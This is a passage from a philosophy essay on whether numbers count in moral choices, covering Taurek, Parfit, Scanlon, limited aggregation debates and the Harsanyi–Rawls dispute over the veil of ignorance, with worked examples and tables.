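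The teaching notes use a museum fire to explain what he meant. You might save five fine paintings from one room rather than one from another, because five are worth more. But someone who helps people out of kindness responds to what matters to each of them, rather than treating them as valuable objects. None of the five people stands to lose more than David does.

Taurek suggested tossing a coin, which would give all six an equal chance. Philosophers disagree about whether he considered this a duty. John T. Sanders reads him as holding that you should give everyone a fifty-fifty chance, even in a choice between one person and ten billion. Doggett, in *What Would Taurek Do?* (2014), thinks Taurek only said what he himself would do. Taurek's question "Why not give each person an equal chance to survive?" is an odd, weak way to state a duty. A duty to toss a coin would also conflict with his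 examples, in which people may save someone they like without tossing one.

Doggett's reading fits the passages he quotes. It also fits what Taurek told the philosopher Frances Kamm, that he became interested in the problem when he had to deal with a conflict among his own children. A parent who settles a quarrel with eeny-meeny-miney-mo hardly wrongs anyone, even if the children's chances aren't equal.

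### Parfit's replies

Parfit accepts that David may save himself but denies that this permission passes to anyone else. Parents ought to give priority to their own children, not to other people's. David may likewise give priority to himself, but a stranger who gives him the drug isn't saving herself. Taurek's view implies that nobody has to accept a minor pain to relieve a stranger's agony. If that permission passed to third parties, the strange result would be that someone who could relieve either one stranger's agony or another's minor pain, without any sacrifice of her own, would have no duty to relieve the agony.

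Parfit thinks few people would let the drug's owner leave five others to die merely because she prefers David. If she loves him, losing him would be terrible for her, which can explain why she may save him. Neither case suggests that she is free to choose when she would lose nothing either way.

Taurek had a further reason for denying that the five deaths are worse. He thought that anyone who prefers the worse of two outcomes is morally deficient, and that David isn't deficient if he prefers to live. Parfit replies that people can prefer the worse outcome without being morally deficient when the better one would demand too great a sacrifice from them.

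The dispute about adding pain is harder. A person might decide that fifty headaches would be worse for her than one migraine, because she would suffer more in total. Parfit thinks "sum of suffering" means the same thing when fifty different people have the headaches. He compares Taurek with C. S. Lewis, who argued that when two people in a room each have a toothache of intensity *x*, nobody suffers 2*x*, and a million fellow sufferers would add no more pain. Parfit asks why Lewis required the pain to be felt by one person but not at one time, since the second requirement would mean that a month of toothache involves no more suffering than its worst moment.

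Taurek may have meant only that pains in different lives don't together make an outcome morally worse. Parfit knew of nobody except Lewis who shared that view. But he allowed for a milder view, because "the urgency of moral claims does not always correspond to the badness of outcomes." Someone who accepts this can choose to spare one person a great harm rather than spare many people small harms, and still choose to save five lives rather than one.

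In a reply to Parfit published in 2021, after Taurek's death, Taurek still denied that anyone can add pain across people, and suspected that the sum was a "metaphysical fiction". Muñoz notes that Taurek had similar doubts about collective beauty, skill and talent. But a nurse ordering painkillers for a ward needs to know how many patients are in pain and how badly, so totals across people clearly mean something, even if five mediocre pianists don't make a great one. Taurek would do better to say that such totals don't matter morally, but he would need a moral argument for that, and doubts about whether the totals exist don't provide one.

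Parfit agrees that the equal chances a coin toss gives are worth something, but thinks the lives are worth more. A toss between David and the five would save three people on average, two fewer than saving the five. Taurek also imagined the five asking David to help pay for a rescue service that would save them instead of him. This would be unfair, and Taurek's solution was again to toss a coin. Parfit points out that it would be just as unfair if David stood to lose only his umbrella, and nobody would toss a coin to decide between saving five lives and saving an umbrella. He thinks the five should pay David's share.

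### Whether equality requires counting

Taurek and Parfit both claimed to treat people as equals. Taurek compared saving the larger group with saving people in order of IQ or social importance. Parfit ended his reply with the words "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Muñoz thinks neither can win the argument by appealing to equality.

He compares their views with voting rules. A rule is anonymous if the result stays the same when people merely swap preferences. Suppose a rescuer can save either Ann or both Bob and Cat, and each votes to live. Majority rule favors Bob and Cat, and if Ann and Bob swapped places, it would favor Ann and Cat. Parfit's view works like majority rule. Under unanimity rule, an option wins only if everyone prefers it, so Ann can block the rescue of Bob and Cat, and either of them can block hers. Neither option wins, which matches Taurek's view that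 the rescuer may choose. Unanimity rule is also anonymous, since everyone has the same veto.

Taurek's view does lack a different feature, responsiveness. Under a responsive rule, one person changing sides is enough to break a tie. Kamm and Scanlon argued that people don't count equally unless their presence can make this kind of difference. But Muñoz points out that some fair voting rules aren't responsive. If a club of five requires a two-thirds majority, a vote of three to two settles nothing. If one of the three changes sides, the vote is three to two the other way and still settles nothing, even though the club treats its members equally.

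Kamm also has an argument that doesn't mention votes. Saving Bob and Cat is better than saving Bob alone, because it is better for Cat and no worse for anyone else. Saving Bob alone is exactly as good as saving Ann. So saving Bob and Cat is better than saving Ann. Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, argues that Taurek can reject this conclusion only by giving up transitivity. He would have to say that saving Bob is as good as saving Ann, and saving Ann is as good as saving Bob and Cat, but saving Bob is not as good as saving Bob and Cat.

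This is less absurd than it sounds if people's lives aren't interchangeable the way a ten-dollar bill and two fives are. Muñoz compares lives to careers in the arts and journalism. If neither career is better, slightly improving the journalism career needn't make it the better one.

Muñoz himself finds Taurek's view "extreme, bordering on incredible" and suspects that no argument from neutral premises can settle whether numbers count. He seems right that equality alone doesn't require a rescuer to take numbers into account. But it is still very hard to believe that she may save David and leave a million people to die.

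### Scanlon's contractualism

Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) presents contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if principles no one could reasonably reject forbid it. The theory rules out adding up small harms, but Scanlon hoped it would not lead to Taurek's conclusion. People can reject a principle only for personal reasons, such as the pain or loss they would suffer if others followed it, and not on behalf of a group. Scanlon originally took this to mean that each person's complaint should be compared only with the strongest complaint of any single person on the other side.

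In his best-known example, a technician is in great pain in the transmitter room of a television company, and his colleagues can help him only by interrupting a match that millions of people are watching. Suppose he would lose 100 points if his colleagues waited for the match to end, and each of ten million viewers would lose a thousandth of a point if the match were interrupted. The viewers would lose 10,000 points between them, so the sum rule requires the colleagues to leave him in pain. If we compare complaints one by one, his loss of 100 points is weighed against a single viewer's loss of a thousandth of a point, so the colleagues must switch off the transmitter, which few people would hesitate to do.

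The same method works badly when the stakes are equal. Suppose Ann is on one rock as the tide rises, Bob and Cat are on another, and a rescuer can reach only one rock. Comparing their complaints one by one produces a tie. Scanlon proposed a tie-breaker in 1998. Ann's complaint balances Bob's, but if the rescuer may still save Ann, Cat can object that her presence has made no difference, since the rescuer could have done the same if Cat had been safe at home.

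Michael Otsuka objected in 2000 that this argument still adds claims together. Cat's claim is no stronger than Ann's, so on its own it can only produce another tie. It breaks the tie only when combined with Bob's claim, so Ann loses to the two of them together. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon accepts that his argument failed to give either Bob or Cat a sufficient personal reason to object. He now thinks it was a mistake to consider only the strongest complaint on each side.

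In his new version, one person adds up the reasons while deliberating. A father deciding whether to keep working can count his wife's need for help and his daughter's wish that he listen to her music practice as two reasons to go home. Similarly, Ann must count both Bob's and Cat's reasons when she asks whether she can reject a principle that favors the larger group. Her own survival gives her a reason to reject it, which balances one of theirs, but the other remains, so she can't reasonably reject the principle.

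It is harder to show that a rescuer must save four people rather than three. Each of the four can object only for her own sake, while the three on the other rock all have reasons against her objection. Scanlon therefore counts the other three members of her group as people who will live if her objection succeeds. Their reasons balance those of the three on the other rock, and her own reason is then enough to decide the case. This gives the right answer, but the rescuer would reach the same one by counting the people in each group, and Scanlon concedes that his view is now closer to utilitarianism.

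Scanlon also needs a new way to protect the technician, since the viewers' reasons might now add up too. He answers that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision. A stranger's momentary enjoyment isn't relevant to whether to relieve someone's great pain, however many strangers there are. But it is relevant to when the company should do routine maintenance, so the company should choose a time when few people are watching. Scanlon admits he has no general account of relevance, and that what counts as relevant is broadly a moral question. One attempt to answer that question is limited aggregation, the view that we may add weaker claims together against a stronger one only if they are close enough to it in strength.

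### Three pills

The cycle that Fleurbaey and colleagues found when comparing complaints against two options at a time can also arise in medicine. Cohen, in *Don’t Count on Taurek*, sets out an example that Otsuka published in 2004. Four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and a doctor has three pills. Each pill restores both arms for any of three patients, who gain nothing from a second. The fourth patient, Susan, needs more pills for the same benefit:

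| Pills for Susan | What Susan regains | Other patients who regain both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 3 |
| 1 | One arm | 2 |
| 2 | Both arms | 1 |
| 3 | Both arms and one leg | 0 |

Giving Susan no pills beats giving her one, because another patient would lose the chance of two working arms so that Susan could have one. By the same reasoning, one pill beats two, and two beat three. But giving her all three pills beats giving her none, because Susan then gains three limbs and nobody else loses more than two. Whichever option the doctor chooses, another option ranks above it by this method.

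The philosopher Kirsten Meyer replied that none of the four has a stronger claim, since all are equally badly off and stand to gain something serious, so the doctor should use a procedure that gives each a chance. Cohen answered with a case from *Star Trek*. Spock and Uhura are falling into a volcano, and burning would hurt Spock far more because he is half Vulcan. Both would suffer terribly, but if Captain Kirk can rescue only one, he should surely rescue Spock.

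Measuring complaints against each person's best available result removes this cycle too, but produces an odd answer. If Susan gets no pills, she is three limbs short of her best result. Under each of the other options, nobody is more than two limbs short. So the method rules out the only option that restores six limbs, and ranks the options that restore five, four and three equally.

### Complaints about X, Y and Z

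In the five-person example, we can measure a person's complaint against a policy by comparing their level under it with either the best they could have had under another policy or the 20 points they have now. Under the complaint test, we then choose the policy whose largest complaint is smallest.

| Policy | Shortfall from the best alternative (A, B, C, D, E) | Largest | Loss from the present (A, B, C, D, E) | Largest |
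|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18, 0, 0, 1, 13 | 18 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 10 |
| Y | 0, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 4 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Z | 20, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 20 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Y wins if we compare each policy with the best alternative, and Z wins if we compare it with the present. When we compare with the best alternative, refusing to add makes Y harder to beat, although people who refuse to add often expect to protect the many from policies like Y. Suppose three more people join the group, each with the same levels as D. Z now has the higher total, 175 points to 173. Y still wins the complaint test, and would even if a million such people joined, because none of them would lose as much under Y as A would under Z.

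Giving extra weight to people who are badly off changes this only slowly. Scanlon is inclined to agree that a person's reason to want help can be stronger if they would be badly off without it. But A has 20 points under Z, hardly more than the 19 that the others have under Y. If we measure complaints by differences in the prioritarian formula's scores, Z beats Y only when *g* is above about 7.5, whereas 2.2 is enough when we add everyone's scores.

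On the first measure, the choice between X and Z also depends on whether Y is available. When it is, the largest complaint is 18 against X and 20 against Z, because A could have had 40 under Y, so X is the better policy. If Y becomes impossible, the largest complaint is 13 against X and 2 against Z, so Z becomes the better policy even though X and Z themselves have not changed.

"Justifiable to everyone" can mean that anyone who objects to a policy would have to ask somebody else to accept a larger loss. It can't mean that nobody has an objection, since every policy leaves somebody worse off than they could have been. A can use the larger-loss test against D, who would gain 4 points from a switch to Z while A lost 20. D can reply that A doesn't have the 20 points yet and would lose nothing under Z. Both appeal to what each person can justify to the others, but they disagree about what counts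 as a loss.

Scanlon's theory doesn't obviously settle this. He once claimed that you can't reasonably reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden other people much more. Parfit objected with the case of Grey, who could give White an organ. Grey would lose a few years of life, and White would gain many more. If missing those years is a burden on White, the claim seems to imply that Grey must donate, but most people think he may keep his organ.

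Scanlon replies that we should consider what living under such a principle would be like. If other people could demand your organs whenever they would benefit more than you, you could never count on keeping them, and White could lose his new organ to someone else the next day. People have strong reasons to want security in what they have. That gives B, C, D and E some grounds for measuring their complaints against Y relative to what they have now, since they may not want a government to take from them whenever someone else would gain more.

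But he thinks the reply fails when a passerby could rescue someone drowning in a pond. The rescue is a small burden to the passerby, and it helps the person in the water just as much if a rule requires it. Y takes only 1 point from each of four people, and A's 20 points might represent a rescue of this kind or a luxury that A has no special claim to. If nobody yet knows who will be A, each person's complaint is about a risk rather than a loss. What the five people can justify to one another may therefore differ between these cases, even though the figures for X, Y and Z are the same.

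## Adding only claims of comparable weight

Many people would save a large number of strangers from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death. Many would also save one stranger from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. Voorhoeve wants a principle that explains both judgments. The sum rule can't explain the second, since enough minor harms will always add up to more than a death. Comparing only the strongest complaint on each side can't explain the first, since dying is worse than being bedridden.

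Limited aggregation is an attempt to keep both judgments by adding up weaker claims only when they are close enough in strength to the claim they compete with. In the typical version that Kowalczyk (2024) gives in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, enough lost arms outweigh a life, but no number of lost fingers does.

### Voorhoeve's principle

Voorhoeve calls his principle Aggregate Relevant Claims. It measures a claim by both the possible benefit and the person's starting level, and adds two rules, which Tomlin sets out:

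- A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
- The right choice is the one that satisfies the largest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

To decide which claims are strong enough to count, Voorhoeve asks what people may do for themselves. Steuwer, who borrows this test in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, gives the example of a person who can save either herself from paraplegia or a stranger from death. She may plausibly save herself, so her claim is relevant to the stranger's and a rescuer should count it. But a person may not cure her own headache instead of saving a stranger's life. She can't complain if a rescuer ignores her headache too, because the rescuer has even less reason to favor her than she has. Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one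 can sympathize*, puts the test in terms of sympathy, so we should count someone's claim if we could sympathize with her wish to put it before the strongest competing one.

It isn't obvious that what I may do for myself should determine which claims a stranger counts. Hart (2022) reports in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance* that Kamm gives more weight to the point of view of the person with the stronger claim, and that Victor Tadros thinks relevance has no deeper explanation of this kind. All three would still ignore the headaches.

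A simpler idea is to keep adding everything but treat death as infinitely bad. Steuwer points out that two deaths would then be no worse than one, and no number of people with paraplegia could outweigh a single death. Another idea is to cap the total badness of any one kind of harm, so that headaches never add up to a death. But if severe disabilities are also capped, saving one more person from disability matters less and less as the numbers grow. Eventually, saving *n* people from a severe disability and one from a headache would be better than saving *n* + 1 from the disability.

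In the five-person example, Voorhoeve's principle favors Y over Z wherever we draw the line between claims that are large enough to count against A's and claims that aren't. A stands to gain 20 points from Y, while D and E would lose 4 each and B and C would lose 1 each. Those losses total only 10 even if all of them count. This ignores people's starting levels, which are nearly the same. The line matters if four more people like D join the group. The 4-point claims then add up to 24, so Z wins if a 4-point claim is relevant to a 20-point one. If it isn't, Y wins however many people like D join.

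### From a headache to a death in small steps

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that enough headaches must outweigh a death. A sprained ankle is worse than a mild headache, but surely not worse than billions of mild headaches. Enough sprained ankles are likewise worse than one broken ankle. If we keep going, we reach some terrible mutilation that would be worse than one death if enough people suffered it. In Norcross's shorter chain, one death is better than a million broken legs, which are better than ten billion mild headaches. If "better than" is transitive, one death is better than ten billion mild headaches.

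Norcross concludes that consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, should permit even killing someone to prevent enough headaches. Voorhoeve's principle concerns whom to rescue, so its supporters can reject that conclusion. But they still have to explain why a rescuer shouldn't let someone die to cure the headaches.

They could break the chain by saying that no number of lesser harms can outweigh a death. But that means giving up the judgment about the bedridden. Norcross adds that it would then be worse for one person to die than for every sentient being in the universe to suffer severe mutilation. He finds a break further down the chain even less plausible.

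Supporters of limited aggregation usually give up transitivity. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, uses three groups to show how the two conflict. She assumes that 100 serious injuries outweigh a death, that 1,000 headaches outweigh a serious injury, and that headaches are too minor to count against a death.

| Choice | Whom to help |
|---|---|
| 1 death or 100 serious injuries | The 100 with serious injuries |
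| 100 serious injuries or 1,000,000 headaches | The million with headaches |
| 1,000,000 headaches or 1 death | The one who would die |

Tomlin thinks this is less troubling than it looks, because Voorhoeve's principle is about which option to choose, and even utilitarians' choices between pairs of options sometimes form a circle. Suppose we have to give a prize to Ann, Bob or Cat. Other people would be happier if Ann won than if Bob did, and happier if Bob won than if Cat did. But Cat would be so miserable at losing to Ann that choosing Cat over Ann would produce more happiness. A utilitarian can reply that "choosing Ann and upsetting Cat" is a different option from "choosing Ann over Bob". A supporter of limited aggregation can likewise say that curing headaches while someone dies is a different option from curing headaches instead of injuries.

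The remaining case is a rescuer who can help any one of the three groups. Voorhoeve compares each claim with the strongest claim in any other option. Because someone's life is at stake, the headaches don't count, and the rescuer should treat the 100 injuries. If the dying person weren't there, she should cure the headaches instead, so his presence changes what she should do even though she doesn't save him. Voorhoeve replies that it would be disrespectful to let him die for the sake of headaches, but not for the sake of serious injuries. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's treatment of such cycles fails.

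Mann accepts Voorhoeve's answer in this case but rejects his method. Suppose 50 serious injuries are enough to outweigh a death, and the options are to save one life, to treat 100 injuries, or to treat 99 other injuries and a million headaches. The last option would win against either of the others alone, because the 99 injuries outweigh the death even without the headaches, and the headaches outweigh the one extra injury. But Voorhoeve's method excludes the headaches because a life is at stake, and so selects the 100 injuries. Respect for the dying person can't explain this, since the 99 injuries already outweigh his claim. Mann concludes that curing a headache can be a reason to choose one option over a particular alternative, but not a reason to choose it overall. Her own rule compares options in pairs and takes into account more than which option wins each comparison.

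Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, also uses risk to argue that one death can be better than many headaches. He claims that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since five deaths would then be likely. If running that risk is better than five million day-long headaches, then one death is better than the headaches too. Most people do accept small risks for small benefits, as when they support a higher speed limit. But each driver gets some of the benefit in return for the risk, while the person who dies so that others can avoid headaches gets nothing.

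### When a group contains different claims

In most of these examples, everyone in a group faces the same harm. Real groups are usually mixed, and this causes further trouble. A scale from Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, makes the problems easier to see. If a lost limb has a weight of 1, the weights are:

| Harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Death | 4 |
| Paraplegia | 2 |
| Lost limb | 1 |
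| Lost finger | ½ |

Lost fingers are too minor to count against a death. Every other harm counts against every other, so five lost limbs outweigh a death.

Tomlin noticed that Voorhoeve's rule is ambiguous for mixed groups. The "strongest competing claim" could mean the strongest claim overall or the strongest one on the other side. He thinks both readings lead to absurd results, which are easy to reproduce with Hart's weights.

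Suppose a claim counts only if its weight is comparable to that of the strongest claim in either group. A lifeboat can reach either 20 people who will each lose a finger or five who will each lose a limb. If a finger counts for half as much as a limb, the larger group's total is 10 and the smaller group's is 5, so the crew set off for the larger group. Then they learn that someone in that group is dying. Death is now the strongest claim, so the limbs still count but the fingers don't. If a death counts for as much as four limbs, the larger group's total falls to 4, and the crew must turn the boat around. This violates what Tomlin calls the Principle of Addition, that adding a claim to a group can't make the group less worth saving.

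Rüger (2020) notes in *Aggregation with Constraints* that some otherwise attractive voting rules have a similar defect, because a voter can make her favorite candidate lose by voting for him instead of staying home. But most people would consider this a fault in a voting rule, and it is harder to accept when lives are at stake.

Now suppose a claim counts only if it is comparable to the strongest claim on the other side. One person in group A is dying, and five people in group B will each lose a limb. If a death weighs as much as four limbs, and a limb as much as two fingers, B wins by 5 to 4. Three people who will each lose a finger then join A, and a billion join B. The three fingers in A count, because a finger is comparable to a limb, but the billion in B don't, because a finger isn't comparable to a life. A now wins by 5½ to 5. Tomlin calls this "moral alchemy". The test also treats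 people with equal claims unequally.

Tomlin also considers a rule that counts all the fingers if any of them count. Suppose a rescuer can save one dying person or 1,000 fingers, and rightly chooses the life. If one person who will lose a finger joins the dying person's group, that finger is weighed only against other fingers, so it counts. All the fingers then count, the group loses by 500 to 4½, and the dying person is left to die because someone with a minor problem joined her.

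Mann (2020), in *The Relevance View*, argues that Voorhoeve's principle survives these objections, and she defends comparing each claim with the strongest competing claim. Treating the three fingers and the billion differently makes some sense, because they compete with different harms, but it is hard to imagine explaining this to the five people who will lose their limbs because of three fingers.

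### Global and local relevance

On all of these readings, a claim either counts throughout a choice or doesn't count in it at all. Hart calls this global relevance. Under local relevance, a claim too weak to count against a death can still count against weaker claims, or after something else has balanced the death.

The two kinds of relevance give different answers when a hospital can treat only one of two wards. Ward A has one dying patient, and Ward B has one dying patient and 100 others who will each lose a hand. Suppose a lost hand is too minor to count against a death. Under global relevance, the hospital ignores the hands and tosses a coin. Under local relevance, the two deaths balance and the hospital chooses Ward B because of the 100 hands, which seems right to Hart. But local relevance also favors Ward B if the 100 patients are replaced by one person with a sore throat. Kamm thinks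 the hospital should toss a coin in that case. Some supporters of local relevance accept choosing Ward B as the least bad result available.

Hart proposes two thresholds, a higher one for outweighing a death and a lower one for breaking a tie between deaths. A lost hand meets only the lower threshold, and a sore throat meets neither. He explains this with Voorhoeve's test. I may not save my hand instead of a stranger's life. But if saving my hand also saves someone else's life, I may do that rather than give the stranger an equal chance.

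Steuwer combines the two kinds of relevance in another way. A rescuer balances claims against one another, starting with the strongest, and one claim can balance another only if they are relevant to each other. Any claims left over decide the choice. But a person with a strong claim can veto counting claims that are irrelevant to hers if counting them would prevent her rescue.

The veto works well in both of Tomlin's cases. In the lifeboat case, four of the five lost limbs balance the death, and the 20 fingers outweigh the remaining limb. The dying person has no reason to veto the fingers, since they help to save her, so the boat carries on. In the case with a billion fingers, B wins if all the fingers count, and also if none do, because the five limbs outweigh the death. The disadvantage is that a patient dying in Ward A can veto the 100 hands too, so the hospital has to toss a coin.

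### Horton's dilemma

Horton (2018), in *Always Aggregate*, claims that every form of limited aggregation faces a fatal dilemma. Hart restates it using hospital wards, in a slightly stronger form:

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 death | 1,000 lost fingers |
| New arrivals | 100 paraplegias | 5 lost limbs |

The hospital can help only one ward. At first it should choose A, because lost fingers don't count against a death. After the new patients arrive, the answer depends on which claims it compares first. If it first compares the five limbs with the death, they outweigh it by 5 to 4. The 1,000 fingers then outweigh the 100 paraplegias by 500 to 200, so the hospital switches to B, even though A has gained more patients than B, and worse cases. This is the first horn of the dilemma, and Hart agrees that it would be devastating.

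The second horn is to keep helping A. This causes trouble if we divide the patients into two separate choices. Between the death and the five limbs, the hospital should save the limbs, and between the 100 paraplegias and the 1,000 fingers, it should save the fingers. Yet on this view, when the death and the paraplegias are in one ward and the limbs and fingers are in another, the hospital should help the first ward. This violates Weak Additivity, the principle that if we combine the winners of two separate choices, and also combine the losers, the combined winners should still win.

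Hart replies that limited aggregation can't satisfy Weak Additivity, whatever its verdict on the merged wards. If we pair the groups differently, the death outweighs the 1,000 fingers and the 100 paraplegias outweigh the five limbs. Ward A's patients now win both comparisons, so choosing Ward B would also reverse the separate results. Supporters of limited aggregation therefore gain nothing by accepting the first horn.

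To avoid it, Hart would match each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. The five limbs are closer to the paraplegias than to the death, so the hospital compares those first. The paraplegias easily outweigh the limbs. Nothing is then left in Ward B that counts against the death, so Ward A wins. Hart thinks this is also more respectful to the people who lose. It is better to tell someone that she will lose a limb because others would have been paralyzed than because others would have lost a finger.

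Hart also thinks that Weak Additivity fails in everyday life. A football team can have the better player in every position and still lose to a team that plays well together. Similarly, whether a lost finger counts depends on what else is at stake. He doesn't think this excuses a switch to Ward B, because the claims added to Ward A are both more numerous and stronger. When we add 100 paraplegias to one side and 1,000 lost fingers to the other, the added paraplegias are stronger claims but fewer, so a reversal is less surprising.

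Horton's objection to violating Weak Additivity involves four buttons. The two on your left save either the dying person or the five limbs, and the two on your right save either the 100 people facing paraplegia or the 1,000 fingers. You may press one on each side. If you press them one after the other, you should apparently save the limbs and then the fingers. But if your arms are long enough to press both at once, it would be permissible to save the life and prevent the paraplegias, and the length of your arms shouldn't affect whether someone survives.

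Hart agrees, and says that the timing doesn't matter. If you can choose freely on each side, these are two separate decisions. They become one decision only if a choice on one side limits your choice on the other, as it does for merged wards. This answers the complaint about arms but leaves an odd result. You could save the life and prevent all 100 paraplegias, and on Hart's view you should do so if the only alternative were to save the five limbs and the 1,000 fingers. But because you can also mix the groups, you should save the limbs and the fingers. The possible combinations form another cycle:

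- Saving the limbs and the fingers beats saving the life and the fingers.
- Saving the life and the fingers beats saving the life and preventing the paraplegias.
- Saving the life and preventing the paraplegias beats saving the limbs and the fingers.

A health minister could therefore change who lives by merging two budgets, even with the same patients and the same money. Giving extra weight to losses had a similar defect, though with a much smaller effect, because the verdict depended on whether ministers put two policies in one bill.

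Hart claims that Steuwer's view still faces a version of the first horn. Mann suggests that her reply to Tomlin could also be adapted to answer Horton. Rüger offers a more modest kind of limited aggregation, in which a very strong individual claim sometimes prevents us from bringing about the best outcome. A supporter of this view can agree that saving 1,000 fingers would be the better outcome and still say that we owe it to the dying person to save her. "Better than" can then remain transitive, although "ought to be chosen over" still isn't. Voorhoeve also accepts that following his principle sometimes produces less good overall.

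### What each answer costs

To keep both of Voorhoeve's judgments, we have to accept that the right choice can depend on an option nobody takes, or on whether two decisions are linked. We also need a line between claims that count and claims that don't. Alec Walen has suggested that a claim's weight could fade as the gap between it and the strongest competing claim grows. That avoids a sudden drop at the line, but the weight still reaches zero somewhere, and people will disagree about whether that happens at a finger, a hand or a leg.

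We could avoid drawing a line by giving up the judgment about the bedridden. We would then save whoever has the strongest claim and use numbers only to break ties. But a rescuer would have to let a billion people become paralyzed to save one life. Hart calls this unacceptable, and few people would disagree.

We can keep transitivity and Weak Additivity if we give up the judgment about minor harms. With Hart's weights, a hospital that always adds would let the patient in Ward A die to save the 1,000 fingers, and would never need to reverse its choice. Even nine fingers would be enough. We could give a death far more weight, but some number of fingers, or of headaches, would still outweigh it.

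John Broome and Michael Huemer think we shouldn't trust our reluctance to let many small harms outweigh a large one, because nobody can imagine such large numbers. Mann (2026), in *The Relevance View*, a summary of her doctoral thesis, disagrees, and her examples suggest why. Most people would treat a million broken fingers before one broken arm, but wouldn't cure a million headaches before saving a life. A million is equally hard to imagine in both cases, so that difficulty can't explain why they add in one and not in the other. Someone who always adds can reply that a million headaches are less bad than a death, and that our intuitions go wrong only with much larger numbers. But they still have to tell the dying person that it would be right to let him die if this cured enough other people's headaches.

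## Arguments that people who disagree could accept one criterion

Every criterion so far has results that many thoughtful people refuse to accept. The sum rule can let someone die to cure enough headaches, and leximin can impose large losses on a million people for a trivial gain to one. People who weigh these costs differently might still come to agree, but there are at least four things they could agree on:

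- a form of words, such as "we should do what is best for everyone"
- a criterion, which means accepting the same test of what makes a policy right
- verdicts on cases, such as that Z is better than X, for whatever reason
- a procedure for settling disputes, such as a vote

People can agree on a theory of happiness, a moral criterion, a procedure or a particular decision without agreeing on the others. Bentham and Mill would both send a man with a toothache to the dentist, despite their different theories of happiness. Two utilitarians can share a criterion and still disagree about a new road because one expects it to keep more people awake than the other does. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, admits that utilitarian judgments are always somewhat vague because they depend on uncertain predictions and comparisons between people. The losers of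 an election usually accept the procedure even though they think the result is a mistake.

People easily agree on the phrase "the best for everyone." A supporter of the headcount rule can apply it to X because nearly everyone gains, a utilitarian can apply it to Y because Y does the most good for the five taken together, and a supporter of leximin can apply it to Z because Z leaves nobody behind. All three would sign a declaration in favor of the best for everyone, but only because it leaves open the choice between X, Y and Z, which they would go on arguing about. The declaration would still have some use, since it would stop a government from ignoring E because of E's religion.

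### Two versions of the veil of ignorance

One way to produce agreement is to remove the information that divides people. A wants Y and E wants Z, but neither would know which to support if they didn't know who they were. Behind a veil of ignorance, people choose principles without knowing which person they will turn out to be. Harsanyi used this idea in 1953 and Rawls first used it in 1957, but they arrived at different criteria.

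In Harsanyi's version, someone choosing between two societies of *n* people assumes that she has the same chance, 1/*n*, of taking each person's place. She then picks the society with the higher expected utility:

(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

This is average utility, so she ends up a utilitarian. She also takes on the tastes of whoever she becomes. To judge a college menu with a lot of fish, for example, she has to consider how much the students like fish, even if she hates it.

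Rawls's choosers don't know their social position or their talents, and they aren't allowed to guess. Rawls accepts that if they used probabilities at all, they could reasonably assume equal chances, but he objects to probabilities that don't rest on evidence. He argues that they would follow the maximin rule and judge each society by the worst that could happen to them in it, which is being its worst-off member.

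| | Harsanyi | Rawls |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being each of the five | 1 in 5 | Unknown |
| Rule for choosing | Highest expected utility | Best worst result |
| Figures for X, Y and Z | 19.6, 23.2, 21.2 | 10, 19, 20 |
| Choice | Y | Z |

The two versions differ over whether to use probabilities and how cautious to be. A chooser with an equal chance of being each person won't necessarily choose Y. Suppose the points measure well-being, and the *g* in the prioritarian formula describes how cautious she is about risking it. Her expected score is then the prioritarian total divided by five, so she switches from Y to Z at the same value as the formula does, about 2.2. Changing the probabilities can also change the choice. If she isn't cautious, and the other four places are equally likely, she prefers Z only when her chance of being A is below 1 in 9.

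### Harsanyi's case against maximin

Harsanyi thinks maximin is a foolish way to make decisions, because anyone who followed it could never cross a street. Suppose you can have a dull, badly paid job in New York or an excellent one in Chicago, but you must fly to Chicago to take the better job. The flight might crash, so maximin requires you to stay in New York, however safe the plane is and however much you want the job.

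Harsanyi also denies that anyone can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone lets you choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins an election and getting $100 if she loses. He infers that you think her chance of winning is at least 50 percent if you choose the first bet, and at most 50 percent if you choose the second. He concludes that a person who follows maximin in effect treats the worst result as almost certain.

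This inference can fail. You might not care which of the two bets you get, yet prefer a $100 bet on a fair coin to either of them because you know the coin's odds. No single probability for the election explains all these preferences. Harsanyi would call them irrational, but then the veil can make people agree only if they first accept his axioms of rational choice.

Harsanyi's moral counterexamples vary in strength. In one, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one of them. The first is otherwise healthy, and the second has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says that Rawls's difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. But if we compare how long each patient has left to live, the worst outcome is the same either way, because one patient dies of pneumonia. Leximin then compares the survivors and favors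 the healthy patient, who would live much longer. Rawls also meant the principle for a society's basic institutions, which rarely make decisions like this one.

Another of Harsanyi's cases is harder to answer. A very expensive treatment would slightly improve the condition of someone with a severe intellectual disability, but society could pay for it only by denying higher education to some of its most gifted members. The difference principle requires the treatment, no matter how many people miss out on higher education or how much they want it. This is a choice about institutions, and it has the same structure as the policy that raised E by a tenth of a point while everyone else lost 11.

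Rawls thought maximin was the principle his choosers could most easily justify to their descendants. Harsanyi argues that the same appeal counts against maximin, because everyone except the worst off could complain that an ancestor had given the worst off too much. In the five-person example, A could complain about losing the chance of 20 points if the ancestors chose Z, whereas nobody could complain of missing more than 4 if they chose Y. So the appeal to descendants favors Rawls only if complaints from badly off people count for much more than other people's, which is part of what he has to prove.

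### Why the veil doesn't settle the dispute

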